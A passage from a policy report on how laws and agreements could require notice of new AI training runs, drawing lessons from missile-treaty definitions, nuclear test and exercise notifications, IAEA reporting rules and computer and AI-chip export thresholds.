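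OpenAI then made narrower agreements, dated 16 November, with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. It presents them as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

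The Accord itself is voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, and it originally had no deadlines. In December, the six companies that signed it agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Step for each company | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
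| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | January 2027 |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments also don't mention training runs, so an auditor might check that a company follows its safety controls without asking for a list of its runs.

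An embedded evaluator with access to the list of computing jobs has a much better chance of noticing an undeclared run than someone who sees only the finished model. But the company still decides which systems the evaluator can enter, and it could train at a site the evaluator doesn't know about. A law could reduce this risk by giving evaluators a right to see every cluster the company owns or rents and requiring the company to tell the regulator whenever it refuses an evaluator's request.

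### Domestic regulators and rival states

A domestic regulator can demand documents, interview employees and punish lies. The EU can request the records behind a computation estimate. California's SB 53 follows what Singer and colleagues call a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and public bodies can check their claims. A regulator still needs people who can understand the evidence, and Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate it.

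A rival state has none of these powers. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral checks, such as satellite images and spying, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps others confirm its claims. Unilateral checks can show roughly how much a country has invested in chips and power, but they don't reliably show what the chips are computing.

Embedded evaluators only partly solve this problem. If METR reported that Anthropic had started no large run since October, the Chinese government would have some reason to believe it, because METR's reputation would suffer if the claim proved false. But METR is an American organisation, and Anthropic can remove some of METR's findings. A foreign government could not tell what had been removed, or whether American officials had pressured the evaluators. The report would also not cover other American companies or a secret government project. Inspectors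 from both countries, or from an international body, would be more convincing, but each government would worry that the inspectors were stealing secrets.

The next table compares what each recipient could check today.

| Fact to check | Domestic regulator with legal access | Rival state without cooperation | Rival state with inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a declared run | Yes, to within about a factor of two | Only an upper limit, from the site's chips and power | Roughly, from chip counts and operating records |
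| No undeclared large runs | Partly; computing abroad is hard to check | Partly; small or hidden sites may escape | Partly; unknown sites remain a problem |
| New architecture or objective | Yes, if experts can read the code and training records | Almost never, except through spying or leaks | Only if the developer reveals valuable secrets |
| AI's share of the work | Partly; logs are clear but their meaning is disputed | Almost never | Partly, if staff can speak freely |
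| Jump in capability | Partly; tests may miss hidden abilities | Only for models it can use | Partly, with proof that the model is the real one |
| Developer's spending | Yes, from audited accounts | Roughly, from visible construction and chip purchases | Roughly, unless accounts are included |

One law could therefore use different definitions for different recipients. A developer might give its own government a confidential notice about a new training objective and let it inspect the code, while the government told a rival state only the site, the dates and an upper limit on the computation. The rival could compare that shorter notice with the number of chips and the power supply at the site, but it would have to take the rest on trust.

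## How arms control defines new missiles and notifiable tests

Governments improve their missiles all the time. An arms-control treaty that counted every improvement as a new weapon would stop routine upgrades, but one that left "new" undefined would let each side build what it liked and call it an upgrade. American and Soviet negotiators spent years looking for wording between these extremes, and then argued about what they had agreed. Other agreements avoid the word "new" and require notice of any missile launch, large exercise or nuclear plant.

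### SALT II's 5 per cent rule

In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. Each promised not to flight-test or deploy new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), except for one new "light" type. The text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* uses a date as the baseline. An ICBM was new if it differed from those already flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in at least one of these ways:

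- a different number of stages
- a different type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- a difference of more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight

Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is roughly the combined weight of its warheads in their reentry vehicles, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys. Under this rule, a country could replace a 20-metre missile with a 21-metre one and call it a modification, but a 21.1-metre missile would count as new.

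The 5 per cent margin came partly from the limits of surveillance. The Carter administration first wanted to ban nearly all modifications, including better guidance systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) recounts that the Soviet side objected, and so did the Pentagon, because the ban would have blocked American plans too. Negotiators also realised that aerial photographs and remote monitoring could hardly detect a change smaller than 5 per cent, so they settled on attributes that each side had some hope of measuring from outside. A more accurate guidance system could make a missile far more dangerous without changing any of these attributes. One American official expected the Soviet Union to make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". A computation threshold for AI would likewise miss changes that make a model more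 dangerous without using more computation.

SALT II also allowed for a design that was still changing. The one permitted new type had to keep the stages and propellant of its first launch, but its size and weight could vary during its first 25 launches, or until deployment began if that came sooner. Measurements from the last 12 of those launches could differ from one another by up to 10 per cent. After that, the 5 per cent margin applied. Each government had to tell the other promptly when it first launched the missile and when the trial period ended.

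The drafters turned other vague words into numbers. For example, a "significant increase" in the number of test launchers meant 15 per cent or more. California does not define "substantially modified", so AI developers have much more room to argue about what it covers.

### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

The Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, in October 1982 and declared it its one new type. In February 1983 it started testing a smaller, single-warhead missile that Americans called the SS-25. Soviet officials called this a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. Timbie (1985) noted in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant to the Deputy Secretary of State* that the United States disputed this claim because of the difference in throw-weight.

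Nobody could settle the matter without knowing how much the SS-13 could carry. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the United States had never obtained complete weight data for that missile. Soviet officials said the American figure for its payload was wrong, and implied that some SS-25 tests had carried a light package of instruments instead of the real reentry vehicle. The Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry, the technical data a missile transmits during a test, and American surveillance ships reportedly missed at least one launch.

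American officials became more certain of a Soviet violation over time. In March 1983, President Reagan said it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of one. A fact sheet from the Reagan Library (1984) called the SS-25 a "probable violation" of the limit on new types and described the evidence as somewhat ambiguous. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, from February 1985, dropped the word "probable". That summer, the Soviet news agency Tass still denied that any second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

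The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the American arms control agency estimated the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 per cent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. The Soviet Union would not disclose the missiles' specifications.

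Akhromeyev's explanation did not need enormous errors. If the American estimate was 18 per cent too low for the SS-13 and 18 per cent too high for the SS-25, the true ratio was:

1.5 × (0.82 ÷ 1.18) = 1.04

That is a difference of 4 per cent, which SALT II allowed. This calculation shows how exact both measurements have to be to tell whether a difference is within the 5 per cent margin, but it isn't evidence that the Americans made such errors.

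SALT II's definition of a new type of missile was quite detailed. Its weak point was the baseline, which included every missile tested before May 1979, even those the other side had never measured properly. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition imprecise and reported that some analysts thought a loophole might allow the SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists thought the United States should have listed the Soviet missiles eligible for modernisation. The treaty did name one older missile, the SS-16, that the Soviet Union could not produce, test or deploy.

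In May 1986, Reagan decided that the United States would stop basing its forces on SALT limits. He cited Soviet noncompliance, but also objected that the Senate had never ratified SALT II and that the treaty would have expired by then even if it had. By June, the American defence secretary counted 72 deployed SS-25s and called each one a violation.

An AI regulator could end up in a similar position. Suppose a developer says in 2028 that its latest model is a modification of one from 2026. The regulator cannot judge the claim if nobody recorded the older model's training computation and method at the time. It should therefore check a declared baseline when the developer files it, while the records and the staff who made them are still there.

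### START I and New START

Later treaties changed the attributes and the margins. The SALT II column below comes from the treaty's agreed statements, and the START I column comes from the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*. The New START margins are in that treaty's protocol.

| Attribute | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
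|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change | Any change |
| Type of propellant | Any change | Any change | Any change |
| Length | More than 5% | At least 10%, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage | More than 3%, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | At least 5%, for the first stage | More than 3%, for the first stage |
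| Launch-weight | More than 5% | At least 10% | Not used |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of at least 21%, together with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length | Not used |

START I widened most of the margins because governments' incentives had reversed. SALT II banned nearly all new types, so a government benefited from classifying a missile as an existing type. START I allowed new types, but it assigned each existing type a number of warheads and banned testing that type with more. This gave a government that wanted to put more warheads on a missile a reason to call it new. According to the official commentary, the drafters wanted a country to put in significant effort, including engineering work and flight tests, before a missile could count as new.

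AI rules give developers reasons to call a model old and reasons to call it new. A developer can avoid sending a notice by calling its model old, so the rules need to let a model change only slightly before it counts as new. A developer might also call a model new to restart its running total of computation, but the European Commission's guidelines already prevent this.

START I also made its measurements easier to check. It banned the encryption of telemetry, with limited exceptions. If a country declared a missile new because of its launch-weight, the other side could weigh both the old and new missiles, or determine their weights by another agreed method. A new missile had to differ from every previously declared type, but it could differ from one in its propellant and from another in its diameter. If a country relied on throw-weight, it had to compare both throw-weight and first-stage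 length with those of the same earlier missile, so it couldn't pick a convenient baseline for each.

SALT II banned "developing" certain weapons, whereas START I banned "producing" them. According to the commentary, the wording changed because a ban on production is easier to verify than a ban on development, and because the two governments had disagreed about what "develop" meant in an earlier treaty. Similarly, a regulator will find it easier to check whether an AI developer has started a large training run than whether its researchers are working towards one.

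New START listed the existing missile types by name. NTI's copy of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* also required each side to exhibit new types so the other could confirm their technical characteristics. New START counted the warheads on each deployed missile instead of assigning a number to each type, so a country had less to gain from declaring a missile new. That probably helps explain why the margins could shrink to 3 per cent. A newly built ICBM became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, which is easier to date than the completion of a design.

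The treaty dealt separately with new kinds of strategic offensive arms, which might not be missiles. Under Article V, a side that believed such a weapon was emerging could raise the question in a joint commission. The article doesn't define "new kind", require the country building the weapon to report it, or specify what happens if the two sides disagree. In 2018 Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, neither of which fitted the treaty's existing categories. The United States could ask to discuss them, but Article V did not oblige Russia to accept limits on either.

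Such a clause would still be useful in an AI agreement, because no list of attributes will cover every invention. It would work better with a deadline for a reply and a duty to supply some basic facts.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had extended it for five years in February 2021, the only extension it allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*), and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks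 Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, the leaders of Russia, China and the United States agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That statement does not replace the treaty's definitions, notices or inspections.

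### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tons of TNT. This threshold was a limit rather than a trigger for notice, but it raised the same difficulty as a computation threshold, because neither side could measure the other's tests exactly.

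Even the country that built a device couldn't predict its yield precisely. According to the Reagan Library fact sheet, the two sides therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This was sensible, but they didn't define "slight" numerically, so it was another term they could dispute.

Outsiders estimated a test's yield from the seismic waves it produced. The conversion depended on the rock. American scientists knew most about explosions at their own site in Nevada, where the ground weakens these waves more than the ground beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. With a formula based on Nevada, a Soviet test would seem larger than it was. Suppose that seismic magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, and that the harder rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would then look like one of:

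150 × 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.8) = about 356 kilotons

In January 1984, the Reagan administration found that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but said the evidence was ambiguous and it could not reach a definitive conclusion. It repeated the finding a year later without making it firmer. The Federation of American Scientists thought the evidence was shaky. It also pointed out that the United States had not ratified the treaty, which provided for an exchange of data that would have helped settle the question.

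To address the measurement problem, each government let the other's scientists measure the yield of a nuclear explosion at its own test site in 1988. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to take measurements on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

AI regulators could calibrate their estimates in a similar way. A developer could let inspectors watch one run and record its chips, electricity use and exact computation. The inspectors could then estimate the computation used in the developer's later runs from the chips and electricity alone. This would narrow the usual twofold uncertainty, at least until the developer changed its hardware or number format.

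### Notice of every launch

Launch agreements avoid most of these arguments because they apply whether or not a missile is new. SALT II required notice well in advance of each planned ICBM launch, but exempted single launches that stayed within the country's own territory. The Soviet Union was large enough to test ICBMs within its borders, so the exemption covered many of its tests.

A separate agreement in 1988 removed that exemption and added missiles launched from submarines. Each government must give the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice is valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that both countries maintain for this purpose. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

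The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends launch notification to more than 140 countries. It is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. Members give notice before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets, which share much of the same technology. A notice includes the general class of the missile or rocket, the planned launch period, the launch area and the direction. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined.

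These notices contain little technical information, which makes them easier for rivals to exchange. Early-warning satellites can also detect the heat of a launch, so a country that doesn't give notice risks being caught. Neither condition holds fully for AI, and the start of a training run produces no comparable burst of heat.

Missile launch notices also serve a different purpose from AI notices. Twenty-four hours' notice is enough to prevent a government from mistaking a missile test for an attack, but evaluators and cyber agencies need weeks or months to prepare for a new AI model. The launch agreements are a better precedent for the short notices that rival states might exchange than for notices to a domestic regulator.

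Article VIII of New START set a broader duty. A country that determined its own actions might create an ambiguous situation had to take measures to increase confidence, which could include giving information in advance. A government could likewise give information before starting a training run that would fill a huge new computing site, whether or not the run crossed a threshold.

### Troop thresholds and the Zapad exercises

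European states have exchanged notices of military exercises since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, partly because an exercise can look like preparation for an invasion. Notice was originally required for exercises involving more than 25,000 ground troops. The Soviet Union sent notice of Zapad-81, a large exercise in September 1981, but the United States found the notice inadequate. The two governments disagreed about what the notice had to contain, and a threshold alone could not prevent that problem.

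Later agreements lowered the troop threshold for notice. The Vienna Document, whose current version dates from 2011, requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. It also sets separate thresholds for tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery, so an exercise with few soldiers but many tanks still requires notice. At 13,000 troops, the host must invite observers from other states.

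The wording leaves loopholes. The troop thresholds apply to forces under a single operational command, so a country can run several exercises at once under different commands and count each separately. If a government orders an exercise without warning its own troops, it can wait until the exercise begins to notify others, and it has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

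Western governments have accused Russia of using these gaps. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, 300 below the number that would have required observers. Western estimates ran from about 60,000 to more than 100,000, partly because analysts disagreed about which exercises to count together. The higher figures included forces in other exercises held at about the same time, which Russia said were separate.

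Russia itself announced a total of about 200,000 participants for the Zapad exercise in 2021, but said that only 12,800 of them were in Belarus and that the exercise complied with the Vienna Document. This makes the charge that Russia divided the exercise more convincing than the charge that it miscounted. The figures don't prove that Russia arranged its commands to avoid observers, because armies also have ordinary reasons to train units separately.

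The observer rule is circular because the host's own count determines whether it must admit observers, who are best placed to check that count. An AI rule that allowed an audit only when a developer declared a run above 10^26 FLOP would have the same flaw. Auditors should also be able to examine a random sample of runs that developers say are below the threshold. An anti-avoidance clause would deal with runs that developers split to stay below it.

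### Notice at the decision to build

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under a 1976 rule known as Code 3.1, a country normally had to give the agency the design of a new nuclear plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. A country could therefore legally spend years building a plant before telling the agency.

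After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme. In 1992 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency set an earlier deadline for countries to report the design of new nuclear plants. Under the modified Code 3.1, a country must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, and must add detail as the project develops. This lets the agency plan its inspections while the design can still change.

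Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003, a few months after its secret enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed. In March 2007, shortly after the United Nations Security Council imposed more sanctions, Iran told the agency that it was going back to the 1976 version. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The agency replied that, under Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side could change such arrangements alone.

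The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after its return to the old rule. By that account, it did not have to report the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But other governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified rule. On the agency's reading of the law, Iran should have reported the plant in either case.

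Moving the notice earlier created a new dispute about when Iran had made its decision. Satellites can photograph construction, but a decision may leave only a few internal documents, which a government can withhold or backdate. A rule that required AI developers to give notice "when a company decides to train a model" would likewise invite arguments about which meeting counted. Erben and colleagues recommend notice when a developer commits chips and money to a run. That commitment leaves contracts and reservations that an auditor can date.

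Iran's reversal also raises the question of who can withdraw from a rule. A developer that sends notices voluntarily can stop just before its most important run. A contract or law that requires notices should state that runs already under way remain covered after a withdrawal.

### An illustrative tolerance rule for AI

The following rule is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed its numbers. It combines the missile treaties' margins with the idea of a declared baseline for training methods. A developer records four attributes of an existing model and how it was made, and must notify others before any run that exceeds one of the margins.

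| Attribute | Declared baseline | Notice required if the new value is |
|---|---|---|
| Total training computation | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | More than double |
| Reinforcement learning, as part of that total | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | More than double |
| Sequential steps the model can take between written tokens | 100 | More than double |
| Largest training run that AI may start without a person's approval | 10^22 FLOP | More than ten times as large |

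Suppose the developer plans four runs:

| Planned run | Total computation | Reinforcement learning | Sequential steps | AI's largest unapproved run | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 100 | 10^22 | No |
| Much more reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 100 | 10^22 | Yes |
| Small model with looped layers | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2,050 | 10^22 | Yes |
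| Update largely managed by AI | 7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 100 | 10^24 | Yes |

None of these runs doubles the total computation or reaches 10^26 FLOP, so a rule based on either would have missed all of them. Each run that requires notice exceeds a different margin, so the recipient can also tell from the margin what kind of change to expect.

Each new model is always compared with the last model that required notice, as with the capability margins, so a series of small changes can add up to one that requires notice. The developer could report expected values before the run and set the new baseline when training ends, as in SALT II's trial period.

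These margins are much wider than the 5 per cent for missiles, but training runs are also measured much less precisely. Suppose an auditor knows the baseline exactly and can estimate the new run to within a factor of two. A fourfold increase in reinforcement learning would then appear as anything between a twofold and an eightfold increase, which is just enough to support a finding that the developer should have sent a notice. If the baseline is also uncertain by a factor of two, the estimate could fall anywhere from no increase to a sixteenfold one, and the auditor can't show that anything changed. The same problem arose in the SS-25 dispute, and the remedy is again to verify the baseline early.

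The margins apply only to increases, because a rule that also covered decreases would require developers to report every small model they trained. A fall in computation can still be important, since it may mean that the developer has found a much more efficient method. When the Soviet Union proposed a one-sided rule during the SALT II talks, American analysts suspected that it wanted room to build a new, smaller missile. An AI developer could exploit the same gap by training a small, efficient model that kept the other three attributes unchanged.

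### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Satellite photographs can show a missile's length and diameter, and its builder has to fly it in the open to find out whether it works. AI training takes place indoors, and of the four attributes in the illustration, only total computation leaves much trace outside the developer. A domestic regulator can demand records of the other three, an authority that neither superpower had over the other.

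A missile's measurements also limit what it can do. A rocket with a throw-weight of one tonne can't deliver five tonnes of warheads over the same range. The four attributes don't limit an AI model as firmly. Two models with the same values for all four may differ greatly in hacking ability because one had better data or a better grader.

The greatest difference is that AI training changes much faster than missiles did. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-13 in 1965 and the SS-25 in 1983, so the negotiators could expect a percentage to remain meaningful for years. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the computation used for post-training doubles about every five weeks, and a developer under the illustrative rule would have to send roughly ten notices a year for that attribute alone. If the margin were widened to allow for this growth and growth then slowed, the rule could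 miss real changes.

Legislatures and treaty conferences can't renegotiate a number that often. SALT II left some definitions to a standing commission, which was to agree on criteria for deciding case by case which future aircraft counted as heavy bombers. An AI rule could similarly fix the attributes in law and let a technical body revise the margins every few months. Each run would be judged by the margins in force when the developer committed chips to it.

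## How export controls and dual-use rules draw their lines

Missile designs changed slowly enough for a percentage margin to last for years. Computers improved much faster, and American officials spent the 1990s raising the threshold above which a company needed a licence to export a computer, because ordinary machines kept exceeding it. Many goods subject to export controls are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, so officials need a way to separate the sensitive ones from the rest. Regulators of chemicals and biological research have the same problem but handle it differently.

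### A computer threshold that rose almost a thousandfold

The United States set its export thresholds for computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas a training threshold in FLOP measures total computation. In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history for Congress. From 1996, the threshold depended on the destination. The later figures in the table are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

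| Year of the change | Licence needed above, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 threshold, many of them would have needed a licence for export to China.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these increases and found most of the reasoning inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that officials set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected manufacturers to be selling 26,000-MTOPS machines widely by early 2001. The law also required the President to tell Congress about every military use of computers up to the new level. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 such uses, but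 the President's report covered 22.

GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts. An AI rule without cumulative counting has the same weakness. Still, officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and the Defense Department concluded in a 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine.

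The 2002 increase followed a letter from a computer industry group. Officials justified it by saying that ten companies would soon sell servers that used 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and came close to 190,000 MTOPS. When auditors contacted the companies for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such a server. Defense officials said that the figure was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

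There is a reasonable case for following the market, since a licence requirement costs American companies sales and protects nobody if a foreign buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. A notification rule is limited instead by how many notices the recipient can read. But an AI regulator could just as easily make the officials' mistake. If it raises its threshold whenever developers say large runs have become ordinary, it is relying on companies with an interest in the answer. It could instead review the threshold on fixed dates, using figures it has collected itself, and state which runs each increase will exempt from notification.

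### An export notice that could become a licence requirement

Under the 1996 rules, computer exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was military. In 1997, companies exported several high-performance computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. If a designated department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

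This rule was a compromise between requiring exporters to give notice and requiring them to get permission. Most could go ahead after a short wait, and officials could examine the few sales that worried them.

The notice threshold also became outdated, and by February 2001 it had risen to 28,000 MTOPS. At first, an increase took effect only six months after the President justified it to Congress. That delay gave Congress time to object, but a new generation of processors could arrive before it ended.

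### Replacing the measure in 2006

MTOPS was also a poor measure, as a Stanford study for the government had found in 1995. GAO reported that the measure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast a computer could move data. Real performance could differ from the official rating by a factor of two.

The replacement arrived 11 years after the Stanford study. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure called adjusted peak performance, which an international export-control group had agreed in December 2005. It counts only operations on long, 64-bit numbers, and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers:

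adjusted performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

A computer's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. Exports to the countries of concern needed a licence if the score was above 0.75. A vector computer performing one trillion operations per second scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while an ordinary cluster performing two trillion scored 0.6 and did not. Officials thought vector machines were more useful for important national security work, and the weights roughly reflected how efficiently each kind ran real programs.

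The bureau had considered including memory and the connections between processors, which would have described performance better. It found that the alternatives either were hard to define or required even more of the manufacturers' private data. AI regulators face the same choice between a crude measure and one that requires developers to reveal more.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also criticised the new threshold, finding that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had attached extensive conditions to its licences for 29 computers. Under the new rule, all but one could go to the same countries without a licence. The Defense Department answered that computers last only three to six years and that nobody could list every military use. GAO replied that a machine too old for the American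 government might still help another country's weapons programme. The same objection applies to a relative threshold for AI, because a training run can still be dangerous when it is no longer exceptional.

Replacing MTOPS took so long partly because Congress had written it into law. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that it needed a statutory change to replace the measure. A law on training runs could name FLOP as the first measure and let the regulator replace it, which may be necessary because assumptions about which operations matter can also become outdated. In 2006, officials excluded operations on short numbers because counting them made ordinary processors look too powerful, but AI developers now do much of their training with 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers.

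### Chips designed to fit beneath the limits

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits:

1. Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

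Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 under the first limit. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The second limit, on link speed, made sense because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links between chips. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its H100. Both were legal to sell in China.

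In October 2023, the department dropped the limit on links. It renamed the first measure "total processing performance" and added a second, performance density, which is the first measure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test stopped buyers from combining several small, advanced chips to replace a large one. For example, a chip with a total processing performance of 1,800 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, so it needs a licence even though it would take three of them to reach 4,800.

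The 2023 rule also created a band for less powerful chips. A company could sell these to China without a licence if it notified the department 25 days in advance, but officials could then require a licence.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Export to China under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
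| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No licence | No licence or notice |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 revision. Its performance was just below 2,400, where the lower band began for a chip of its density. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when a model answers questions, but neither version of the rule measured memory speed. In April 2025, the government wrote directly to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20 anyway. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes such letters as an increasingly common way to impose extra licence requirements on particular exporters and products.

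Companies can see from a published limit what they may sell, so it isn't quite fair to call these chips evasion. Nvidia also had to give up much more performance to comply with the later version of the limit than with the 2022 version. The A800, built for the 2022 rule, lost a third of its link speed but none of its calculating speed, so it kept most of what Chinese developers wanted. The H20, built for the later rule, had only about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed. Drafters of an AI notification rule should therefore ask how much ability a developer would lose by reducing the attribute the rule measures, because developers will reduce it if they lose very little by doing so.

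Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the first rule, and the department took a year to change the limits. An annual review of a notification rule would be too slow to deal with a workaround like that, so the regulator would also need a way to act between reviews.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are the parameters set during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy of the model.

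The rule exempted models whose weights the developer had published, since a licence can't stop people from copying a file that is already on the internet. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, so the effective threshold could rise without officials revising it. But a notification rule shouldn't automatically copy the exemption for published weights. A government may want to know about a large run even if the developer plans to publish the weights, and perhaps especially then, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

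*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted only two publicly available models above the threshold in April 2025. It also notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security could adjust the threshold.

The control was never really tested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the administration promised a replacement without saying what form it would take or when it would come. Former official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the old controls on models were not being enforced. By then, the government had restricted two models in another way.

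### Chemicals: a list backed by a purpose clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a list of chemicals, in three schedules, to determine what states must routinely declare and let inspectors check. It uses a separate definition, the general-purpose criterion, to determine what they may not do. This criterion treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, medicine or research, and the exception applies only if the type and quantity suit that purpose.

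The quantities that trigger a declaration depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry uses it:

| Group | Examples | When a state must declare a site |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Nearly all production, apart from laboratory amounts under 100 grams a year |
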